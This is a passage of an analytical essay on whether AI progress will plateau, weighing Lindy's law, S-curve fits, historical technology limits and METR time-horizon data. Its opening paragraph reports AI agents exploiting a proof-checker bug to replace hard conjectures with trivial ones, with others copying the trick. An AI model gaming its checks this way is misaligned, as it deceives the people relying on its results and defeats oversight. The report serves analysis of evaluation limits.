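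Evaluation could hold back any approach that depends on automatic feedback. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Training on such feedback would reward cheating, and people can't check everything by hand, especially once AI systems produce work that experts struggle to judge.

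Governments could slow the whole field deliberately, even if it had reached no technical limit. Accidents or a public backlash could lead them to cap the computation used in training runs, although Genewein and colleagues think economic and military competition might override such caps. A cap would restrict a large world model as much as a large language model, even if both were still improving quickly.

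## The view that progress outlasts its methods

Someone could accept every obstacle in that table and still doubt that anyone knows when each will start to matter. People who expect AI to keep improving usually begin with this doubt. They argue that progress in AI has already outlasted several of the methods that drove it, and that forecasters tend to announce the end of such trends too early. Their argument doesn't require scaling to last forever or any particular successor to work.

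### Limits that nobody can locate

Scott Alexander made this case in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He objects to the assumption that an exponential trend will end right around the time of the forecast. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and the rates kept falling. Solar power forecasters made the same mistake, predicting year after year that growth would level off. The worst error he cites is an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026, shortly before a new model departed from the curve.

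Alexander picked these forecasts because they failed, so they aren't evidence of how often such forecasts fail. But they show that knowing a ceiling exists doesn't help much in predicting when progress will reach it.

Physics explains why towers and hot-air balloons will never reach the moon, but no known law sets a similar limit on language models, as Nicholas Carlini (2025) points out in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. This makes it harder to predict when they will hit a ceiling. Critics have proposed supposed limits, and Carlini, a machine-learning researcher who was about to join Anthropic, lists several that models had already partly passed. One was that a model can't do better than its training data, yet models trained on the chess games of weak players learned to play at a higher level than in any game they had seen. Another was that a model can't solve problems that need many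 steps, because it performs a fixed amount of computation per token. A chain of thought gets around this by spreading the work over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

Carlini says that an unknown limit could still be close. He believes that something fundamental will eventually get in the way, though he has "no earthly idea" what. In March 2025 he considered it possible that language models would outperform human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, and also possible that they would plateau after a year or two. He compares such a plateau to the American space programme, where anyone extrapolating from the 1960s would have expected a base on the moon. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within five more and never recovered.

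### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it. When nobody understands the process, he falls back on Lindy's law and expects the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The law follows from a simple assumption. Suppose a trend lasts T years in total and we come across it at a random moment. The fraction of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend's age is uT, and (1 − u)T years remain. The remaining time is at least x times the age whenever (1 − u)/u is at least x, which means that u is at most 1/(1 + x). Therefore

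P(remaining time ≥ x × age) = 1/(1 + x)

Setting x to 1 gives a probability of one half, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again as it already has. The 90% range runs from another 1/19 of its current age, which it has a 95% chance of reaching, to another 19 times that age, which it has a 5% chance of reaching.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Median end | 90% range for the time remaining | Chance of ending within two years |
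|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, the deep-learning boom | 14 years | 2040 | 9 months to 266 years | 13% |
| 2019, the scaling of language models | 7 years | 2033 | 4 months to 133 years | 22% |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 years | 2028 | 5 weeks to 38 years | 50% |

Alexander uses 2019, which gives his forecast of seven more years and his 22% chance of less than two. He thinks anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either model its progress explicitly or explain why Lindy's law isn't their default. But by his account, forecasters who model chips and data centres expect that scaling can continue at its current rate for "another few years", and are unsure what happens after that. Lindy's law may therefore be more optimistic than the detailed models about how long scaling can keep its current pace.

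### Problems with the rule

The three rows of the table describe the same technology in the same year, but the chance of a stop within two years ranges from about one in eight to one in two. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* treats the question of how to define the thing being dated as a "shallow" criticism that a more careful statement of the prediction would fix. That is harder to do with AI, because people disagree about whether reasoning training began a new trend or extended an old one.

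Alexander says a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has, but Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the mean and median remaining time can't both equal the present age. Under the formula above, the median equals the present age and the mean is infinite. Making the mean equal the age instead changes the probability to 1/(1 + x)². For a trend dated from 2019, the median then drops from seven years to 2.9, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%.

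People also don't usually come across trends at random moments. Ray Kurzweil observes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that hardly anyone notices exponential growth while the numbers are small. The public didn't notice when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years in the 1980s, but did a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million. Suppose nobody notices a trend until half its life is over. Then u lies between 1/2 and 1, and the remaining time is always less than the trend's present age, with a median of a third of that age. For a trend that began in 2019, the median is 2.3 more years. Late notice can also cause the opposite error, an underestimate of the remaining time, if people date a trend from when they noticed it.

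The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), he examines the version of the rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made famous, and shows that a random moment justifies the formula only while the age is unknown. Once we know the age, a, the probability becomes

P(remaining time ≥ x × a) = S((1 + x)a) / S(a)

where S(t) is the chance that something of this kind lasts longer than t. The answer now depends on what we already believed about such things. It matches Lindy's law at every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that no particular length of time is typical.

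Caves illustrated this with dogs. About half the dogs in a large random sample are in the first half of their lives, but a dog that is already 12 almost certainly isn't. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered Gott two-to-one odds on a $1,000 bet for each of the six that were over ten. Gott would win a bet if the dog lived to twice its 1999 age. He declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

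Gott's own tests look better. Ord reports that 42 of the 44 Broadway plays running on the day Gott's paper appeared had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95% range, and that 94% of 313 world leaders also fell within it. But that range for the time remaining runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a trend that began in 2019, that would mean between nine weeks and 273 more years. Gott also included every play running and every leader in office on one day, however long they had run or served, and Caves accepts that the rule works for samples like that.

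The best defence of Lindy's law is one that Ord develops from an idea of Laplace's. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending each year, but we don't know what that chance is. If its hazard rate could equally well be anything from 0 to K, the average chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

After a while this is close to 1/(Kt), the form that Caves requires. We learn from the trend's survival that it was probably sturdy all along, but age doesn't make it sturdier.

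This defence fails if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. The hazard for scaling may rise this way, since training costs nearly triple each year and each further year of growth needs much more money and electricity than the last. Lindy's law fits the field as a whole better because researchers can switch methods when one gets too expensive, provided that a cheaper one is available.

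### The wait for the next paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the same rule to breakthroughs. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine more years. Deep learning was 16 by his dating, so the median wait for an advance on that scale is 16 years. The rule gives a 25% chance that each wait will be at most a third as long, which is three years for the first and about five for the second. Even someone who agrees with LeCun or Marcus should therefore allow a one-in-four chance that the missing paradigm will arrive by about 2030, roughly when believers in language models expect AGI anyway.

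Alexander considers these waits an upper bound. Ideas may get harder to find, but the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems will increasingly help them. He also doubts that the next paradigm has to start from scratch. The human brain is a neural network, so he expects AGI to use neural networks too, and probably deep learning.

Together, the two posts are less reassuring than either alone. Suppose the median time left for language-model scaling is seven years, the median wait for a successor is nine, and both follow Lindy's law independently. The chance that scaling ends before the successor arrives is then about 54%. Alexander would reject the independence assumption, because he expects laboratories to search much harder once scaling stops producing gains. That is plausible, but the length of the gap would then depend on how good the untested ideas are,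 and the transformer's age is no evidence of their quality.

### Five technologies of computing

The best-known historical argument for uninterrupted progress is Kurzweil's. He holds that each technology provides exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, then a new one takes over and growth continues. The overall exponential is a succession of S-curves. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. Mechanical calculators gave way to electrical relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 without interrupting the trend.

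Kurzweil was partly right. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly when cloud computing and new types of chip are included. But the fall has slowed since the mid-2010s, whereas he expected it to keep accelerating. The OECD's figure of about 30% more computation per dollar each year implies a doubling about every 2.6 years.

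The early part of the chart is also open to dispute. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimates that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, or about 2% a year, and that computer power then grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. If speed per dollar had doubled every three years, it would have risen about a thousandfold between 1910 and 1940 alone. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus again finds a major break in the trend around the war. On his figures, computing improved slowly for a long time before its rapid growth began, and no smooth curve through 1910 would have predicted the change.

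Kurzweil also chose his machines and technologies in hindsight. The machines in his chart were famous ones, and it is easy to arrange the winning technologies in a line once we know which ones won. Computing is a favourable example, since people study it largely because it kept improving, and a chart of airspeed would have been less encouraging.

Kurzweil's trend in the price of computation could continue perfectly smoothly while progress in AI became very slow, because computation is only an input. With the exponent of 0.05 from the scaling law, 30% more computation a year lowers a model's loss by about 1.3% a year, compared with 12% from cheaper computation, bigger budgets and better algorithms together.

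### Two claims about the future

Alexander, Carlini and Kurzweil are often cited for the same conclusion, but they support claims of very different strength. The weaker claim is that we have no particular reason to expect AI to stop improving now. *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) makes this point, saying that we don't know that AI will keep getting better or when it will stop. It notes that Marcus claimed deep learning was hitting a wall a year before GPT-4, and that news reports suggested another wall in late 2024. Carlini's argument supports the weaker claim, and Lindy's law roughly supports it too. That claim is enough to answer someone who argues that AI must be about to stall because all technologies have limits.

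The stronger claim is that a successor always arrives. Kurzweil makes this claim about technology in general, and Alexander comes close to it in predicting that scaling would soon resume after hitting a wall. Computing has had four handovers between five technologies. Under Laplace's rule, which Ord also discusses, the chance of failure after n successes in a row is 1/(n + 2), so the next handover would have a one-in-six chance of failing. That estimate is optimistic for a field that nobody selected for its unbroken record. Four successes in a row are also unsurprising if handovers often fail. With a failure rate of one in five, they would still happen 41% of the time.

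The pattern of successive S-curves also allows a pause of any length between one curve and the next, whether one year or 20.

Alexander places the burden of proof on people who expect AI to fall short. Carlini would normally place it on whoever claims that a machine can do everything a person can, but he wonders whether a trend that has held across six orders of magnitude shifts it to the doubters. It seems fairer to ask more of whoever makes the more definite claim. Someone who says only that AI might or might not stall by 2030 doesn't need a detailed model, but anyone confident of either outcome has to explain what will stop progress or what will sustain it.

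## Foreseeing the limit of a single technology

The most direct way to justify a forecast that AI will stall is to find the performance limit of its leading approach before AI reaches it. Richard Foster, who plotted S-curves of performance against effort, believed managers could do this for industrial technologies. In his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, he argued that a company that worked out a technology's limit from physics would know how much improvement was left and could move to a new technology before its rivals forced it to.

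*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) summarises Foster's example of the sailing ship. Sails convert wind power into motion with limited efficiency, so refining the design can't raise a ship's speed beyond a certain point. Foster was writing long after steam had replaced sail, though, and a nineteenth-century shipowner could not have worked out from the physics alone how much more speed sail could offer or what it would cost.

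A theory by Devendra Sahal, which Henderson also describes, is closer to the argument about scaling. Sahal thought that engineers usually develop a successful design by changing its scale or making it more complex, until it collapses "under its own weight". The theory is plausible, but it gives no way to tell in advance what size is too large.

### Propellers and the speed of sound

Engineers did foresee one important limit. A propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft while it spins, so its tip travels faster than the aircraft does:

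v_tip = √(V² + (πnD)²)

V is the aircraft's speed, D is the propeller's diameter and n is the number of turns per second. As the tip approaches the speed of sound, shock waves form, drag rises sharply and the propeller loses efficiency. The tip of a three-metre propeller turning 25 times a second moves at about 236 metres per second even when the aircraft is standing still. Near the ground, where sound travels at about 340 metres per second, the tip reaches the speed of sound when the aircraft flies at about 880 km/h. At 10,000 metres, where colder air slows sound to about 300 metres per second, this happens at about 670 km/h.

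Engineers could do this calculation in the late 1920s, when most aircraft flew at less than half that speed. The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), called this a "presumptive anomaly", in which the existing technology still works well but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something else will work much better. Aerodynamic theory also suggested that a well-streamlined airframe could fly close to the speed of sound, so the propeller would reach its limit first. This gave jet engine pioneers a reason to look for a replacement while propeller aircraft were still getting faster.

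Their forecast was precise because it covered only which part would fail and at roughly what speed. It didn't show that a jet engine would work, or how long aircraft speeds would keep rising if one did. Constant also studied this anomaly because it turned out to be real, so his case doesn't show how often such predictions succeed.

### The limit that kept moving

Henderson studied optical lithography, a technology whose predicted limit was wrong for more than 15 years. In this process, a machine called an aligner prints circuits onto silicon wafers by projecting a pattern, the mask, through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating, the resist. Narrower lines make chips faster and cooler. In the late 1960s the lines were 10 to 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide.

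The narrowest line an aligner can resolve follows from a formula in optics called the Rayleigh criterion:

R = k·λ / NA

λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens, and k is a constant that depends on the lens, the resist and the manufacturing process. In the late 1970s experts put k at about 1.0. They believed that wavelengths below about 0.24 microns were impractical and that numerical apertures could not go much above 0.167. The limit was therefore 1.0 × 0.24 / 0.167, or 1.44 microns. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, so experts expected one of them to take over soon.

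The figure for the aperture came partly from what chip makers needed. A lens projects a sharp image only within a certain distance above and below the wafer. This depth of focus is

F = 0.5·λ / NA²

so a larger aperture shrinks F faster than it shrinks R. Dividing one formula by the other gives F/R = 0.5 / (k·NA). Chip makers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the width of the line. With k at 1.0, that requires an aperture of no more than 0.167.

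The table keeps the wavelength at 0.24 microns and changes only the assumptions that later proved wrong.

| Assumptions | Aperture | k | Narrowest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert view in the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| Larger lenses, with a depth of focus equal to the line width | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| The same lenses with better resists and process control in production | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 microns |
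| The same lenses with the best results from research settings | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

Most aligners in the late 1970s used reflective lenses, which are very hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Machines with refractive lenses, which bend light through glass, appeared in 1978, but it was not clear until 1980 that chip makers would widely accept them. Nikon and Canon then entered the market and made several breakthroughs in lens design. Meanwhile, chip makers learned to work with a third of the focal depth they had once demanded, and better resists and process control lowered k. By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected optical lithography to lose its leading role within three or four years. But *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* (Hogan, 2002) reports that optical machines were routinely printing lines narrower than that.

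The Rayleigh criterion remained correct, but the experts mistakenly treated the values current at the time as permanent. Henderson attributes this to years of gradual improvement on one design, during which people stopped noticing their assumptions. She used the costs, sales and history of every commercial product development project from 1962 to 1986, along with interviews with more than 100 people in the industry. However, she studied only one technology, and she chose it because it had outlived so many predictions.

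The rivals of optical machines had to draw ever finer lines to replace them. The first X-ray aligners were designed for lines of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a replacement had to reach about 0.1 microns. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The electrical engineer Fabian Pease recalls that electron beams were already drawing lines narrower than 0.1 microns in 1960, yet they never displaced optical machines. He concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to replace it.

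Henderson also points out that people could easily have learned the opposite lesson. If X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians would have explained that it had reached the limit set by the wavelength of light, and the Rayleigh criterion would have seemed to prove them right. A technology can fit Foster's curve in retrospect even though every forecast of its limit was wrong. Henderson's chart of line width against cumulative research effort looks like the textbook life cycle, with rapid early gains and slower, more expensive ones later.

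### One component, several limits

Clayton Christensen found a similar problem in disk drives. His 1992 study, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, compared manufacturers that used the same kinds of component, such as the magnetic heads that read and write data. Some switched early from ferrite heads to newer thin-film ones. Others kept improving ferrite heads well past the recording density at which the first group had given up on them. If physics alone had set the limit, the companies should have reached it at about the same point, but many had instead reached the limit of their own skill, patience or budget.

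According to Henderson's summary, Christensen thought the technology was too complex to forecast accurately, and that predictions of a limit could be self-fulfilling. A company that believes a component is near its limit moves its researchers to the replacement. The old component then improves more slowly at that company, and its charts show the expected plateau. Someone who saw only those charts couldn't tell that the company had caused the plateau by acting on its forecast.

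An old technology can improve quickly when it faces competition. Henderson cites research by James Utterback and Linsu Kim on iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting. Iceboxes improved dramatically once electric refrigerators appeared, as did steam locomotives once diesel arrived. Better gas lamps nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. Slow progress before the rival appeared would have been a poor guide to how much the older technology could still improve.

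These cases also raise the question of what exactly is supposed to reach a limit. The experts of the late 1970s were roughly right about reflective lenses. They were wrong about aligners, because manufacturers could change the lens, and even more wrong about optical lithography as a whole, because resists and factory practice were improving too. Similarly, processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, but the computers built with those processors continued to improve.

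A forecaster can make a plateau appear or disappear by defining the technology more narrowly or more broadly. A single component is more likely to have a limit that can be calculated, but people who buy the finished product may hardly notice when the component reaches it. People usually care about the broader technology, which offers more ways around an obstacle. If the definition is so broad that any replacement counts as the same technology, a limit is almost impossible to find.

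### Long pauses that were not the end

Even with the unit settled, a flat stretch on a chart may be only a pause. In 2005, the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies and found that performance typically stayed flat, jumped and then stayed flat again, rather than following a single S-curve. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for many years and fell behind a rival, arc discharge. After almost 20 years it improved substantially and regained the lead. An engineer who fitted an S-curve during the stagnation could reasonably have concluded that gas discharge had reached its limit.

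*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this pattern could improve forecasts. For lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries, the researchers recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as lumens per watt for lamps. Their "step and wait" model uses a technology's own history and that of the others to estimate the size of the next jump and the time until it arrives. The average wait under this model was about 20 years for incandescent lamps and 15 months for magnetic storage.

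They then hid the last five years of data for 25 technologies and used each model to predict them. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 1.22. In the last column, the models also used information such as a technology's year of introduction and the number of its competitors.

| Model | Assumed path | Error without extra information | Error with it |
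|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Growth with no ceiling | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Step and wait | Irregular jumps | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Without the extra information, all three S-curves beat the exponential, which gives some support to the idea that improvement slows. An S-curve's main advantage should be that it places the ceiling correctly, but all three did worse than a forecast of no change from the last observation, and the most accurate model has no ceiling.

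The result depends partly on the length of the test. If a technology typically goes ten or 20 years between improvements, a five-year test will favour a forecast of no change, although that forecast must eventually fail. The hidden years were 2005 to 2009 for every technology, so an unusual period could have affected them all. The researchers also designed the winning model themselves. With the extra information, that model was the best or equal best for ten of the 25 technologies. The logistic curve was the best or equal best for five, so some technologies do seem to follow an S-curve for at least the length of the test.

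A temporary lead can be as misleading as a temporary plateau. Sood and colleagues describe how flat LCD monitors first overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. Tubes regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes, a choice that the evidence from resolution supported for part of that period, while Samsung backed LCDs and became the largest manufacturer.

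### Forecasts that ignore the ceiling

Two larger tests asked how well people could have predicted costs without looking for a limit at all. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted six formulas to the data up to some past date, then compared the predictions with what happened next. The two best-known formulas are

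Moore's law: cost = B·e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)

where t is time, x is the total number of units ever produced, and B, m and w are constants. Under Moore's law in this general form, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. None of the six formulas includes a floor below which cost can't fall.

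Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. The typical error grew slowly, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 for each further year ahead, but the error for a particular technology could still become large. Using Moore's law and data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They left one formula, which combined the two laws, out of the final comparison because it fitted past data well but predicted new data badly, a sign that it was flexible enough to fit noise in the past data.

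The two laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If total production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B·e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m equal to w times g. For example, if cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production (w ≈ 0.32) and total production grows by 25% a year, cost falls by about 7% a year. That decline would slow if production grew more slowly, even though it looks as if time alone causes it. The scaling law for language models has the same form as Wright's law, with computation in place of production, so a steady trend on a chart of AI progress by date could also slow if computation grew more slowly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up on both laws, confirms that Wright's law does only slightly better and that the two usually err in the same direction.

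Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated cost as a random walk with drift. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each forecast they averaged the last five yearly changes and extended that average into the future. This allowed 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 reached no more than 20 years ahead. The expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's yearly volatility, is

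(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past changes used and τ is the number of years ahead. The first term in the second bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The other comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates when the forecast reaches further ahead than the history behind it. Farmer and Lafond found that a version of this formula, adjusted for the tendency of shocks to persist, described the actual errors well.

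The formula also shows why such a method is poor at detecting a ceiling. The cost of computer memory chips in the data fell by about 36% a year, with a yearly volatility of 0.38 on the logarithmic scale, so a ten-year forecast would predict a 90-fold fall. With five years of data (m = 5) and a ten-year horizon (τ = 10), the typical error is √60 × 0.38, or about 2.9, which is a factor of 19. If the cost had stopped falling after five years, the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 9.5, less than its typical error. With 20 years of data the typical error drops to a factor of about five, so the halt would stand out more, but a miss of that size would still not be very unusual.

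The choice of technologies made the results look better too. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the start of that period couldn't have known which ones to drop. Most of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and much of their data stops in the early 1970s because it comes from a book published in 1972. If any of these chemicals stopped getting cheaper after that, the data wouldn't show it.

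Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but find that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is good evidence for extending a trend over five or ten years, with wide margins of error, when nothing better is available. Expert judgement isn't obviously better. The lithography experts were too pessimistic, and Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades experts were too optimistic about American nuclear power, underestimating its cost by a factor of about three.

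None of this research measures how often people correctly predicted a technology's limit. Constant's case is a clear success, Henderson's is a series of failures, and the statistical tests barely examine limits.

### When a limit is predictable

The aircraft engineers and the lithography experts both began with correct physics, but only the engineers foresaw their limit correctly. No budget or ingenuity can change the speed of sound. In lithography, the wavelength was only one of three terms in the formula, and people could improve the other two.

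As Carlini noted, language models have no known physical bound. The scaling law is a curve fitted to measurements, so it is closer to Moore's law than to the Rayleigh criterion. Its floor, L∞, is a real bound on prediction error, but researchers must estimate it from the same measurements, and they don't know what a model close to the floor could do. Chips and electricity are physical constraints, but more investment or a better algorithm can relax them, so they are more like the chip makers' demand for focal depth than like the speed of sound.

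The propeller forecast also assumed a fixed design, but it applied only while aircraft used propellers, and everyone could see when they stopped. The lithography forecasts assumed a fixed design without saying so, and failed when manufacturers changed the lens. Developers of language models have changed much more than that by adding reasoning training, using more inference compute for each answer and connecting models to software tools. A forecast for pretraining alone, with one kind of network and a fixed stock of text, could meet the condition of a fixed design and might well be right, as the forecast for reflective lenses was. LeCun's claims about "pure" language models are somewhat like this, but they then don't apply to the systems that he says are no longer pure. Critics can make the limit easier to predict by narrowing the claim, but a narrower claim has less bearing on whether AI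 will stall.

A predicted limit can be checked only if it uses a measure that keeps its meaning, such as speed in kilometres per hour. Farmer and Lafond give the kilowatt-hour as another good example and the television set as a bad one, because a modern set does far more than an old one. Competition can also move to a different measure, as it did when LCD monitors offered compactness and buyers no longer compared monitors on resolution alone. A stable measure doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, since the experts got the limit on line width wrong even though microns kept their meaning.

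The most stable measure of language models, their loss on a fixed set of text, is also the one users care about least. Tests of ability are closer to what users want, but models master the tests and researchers replace them, as Chollet has done twice with ARC-AGI. METR's time horizon has a stable unit, human working time, but its 16-hour limit means it could not show whether language models had stopped improving at tasks that take a person a week.

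## S-curves fitted to AI capability

Even without a physical limit from which to calculate a ceiling, a forecaster can look for signs that progress has begun to slow. METR's time horizon is a natural measure to use because it has no built-in maximum and its values go back to 2019. How much a fitted curve can reveal depends on how far an S-curve departs from an exponential before it levels off, and on whether the measurements are precise enough to show the difference.

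### The gap between the two curves

An S-curve with ceiling K starts out along the exponential E(t) = K·e^(r(t − t0)). Dividing one by the other gives

P(t) / E(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t0))) = 1 − P(t)/K

and therefore

(E − P) / E = P / K

The S-curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 10% when the curve is at 10% of its ceiling and 50% at the inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling.

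The uncertainty in METR's measurements is much larger than the early gap between an S-curve and the matching exponential. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. If Opus 4.5 was at 10% of the S-curve's ceiling, the exponential would be at 356 minutes. If it was already at the inflection point, the exponential would be at 640 minutes. Both values are inside the interval.

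Errors in a measurement also become much larger errors in the ceiling, because K = P / (1 − P/E), where K is the ceiling, P is the measured value and E is the value the exponential predicts. Suppose an exponential fitted to earlier models predicted 640 minutes for Opus 4.5. A measured value of 320 minutes would then imply a ceiling of 640 minutes, and a value of 170 would imply a ceiling of 231. A value of 729 would imply no ceiling, because it is above the exponential. All three values are within METR's interval for the model.

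METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. It says that growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that fitting only the left side of the curve can turn small differences in the data into "wildly different asymptotes". This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

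A forecaster would use many models, which helps somewhat. In an essay for METR, one of the main researchers behind the time horizon writes that comparisons between models are a little more precise than the individual values because performance is correlated. But forecasters have to estimate the exponential from the same noisy values, and a slightly slower exponential can account for much of an early slowdown. They also have little time before the inflection point. The climb to it from 10% of the ceiling takes about 3.2 of the original doubling times, or about 14 months at METR's doubling time since 2023 of 131 days.

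### A plateau dated to June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues report that METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), had tried an S-curve on earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

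Ge, Bastani and Bastani also built a model with two parts. For a reasoning model released on date d, the horizon is

h = γ1·b(d)·(1 + γ2·r(d))

where b is the ability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. For models without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. When b and r are both S-curves, the inflection point for base models falls on 21 November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026. The smooth trend in METR's chart would then be the work of two technologies in succession, since a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing quickly until the last one bends.

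The June 2026 date was more than six months later than the newest model in the data, so the data can't establish it firmly. The data also couldn't test whether a plateau would come, because both b and r level off by assumption and the measurements affect only when that happens.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and measured horizons in minutes.

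| Curve | What the fit was designed to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 |
| Two parts, both S-curves | Success rates on tasks | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of the horizons | 339.93 |
| Two parts, both splines (flexible curves) | Success rates on tasks | 511.80 |
| Two parts, both exponentials | Success rates on tasks | 2,874.67 |

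Ge, Bastani and Bastani warn that it is unfair to compare the errors in the last column, which make the single S-curve seem 12 times as accurate as METR's exponential. Of the five models, only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise that quantity. The researchers also measured each error on the same data used to fit the model, and their models have more adjustable constants than METR's.

Because the score uses squared errors in minutes, it depends almost entirely on the last few models. Missing a horizon of 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the total before averaging, while missing a horizon of five minutes by 20% adds one. The fit for METR's exponential weights those two misses equally, so the curve is less accurate on recent models and more accurate on early ones, which barely improves its score in this table.

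The three versions of the two-part model are easier to compare because Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted all of them to success rates. Among these versions, S-curves did far better than exponentials, though the comparison still used the same data as the fitting.

They concluded that the data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, and that a plateau deserves serious consideration. The calculation above supports both conclusions, but not the stronger statement in their abstract that the data do not support exponential growth.

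### What later models did

The single S-curve implies a ceiling that could be checked against later models. Its inflection point falls between OpenAI's o3, which METR put at 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, at 109. The ceiling is twice the value at that point, or roughly 200 minutes.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | Horizon on the original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
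| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | Not given |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not measured | 719 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Not measured | At least 960 |

Opus 4.5 exceeded the implied ceiling on the original tasks, which Ge, Bastani and Bastani also used. METR had added the model to the chart seven weeks before the date of their paper, but the paper does not include it. One model was weak evidence, however, because its measurement had an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

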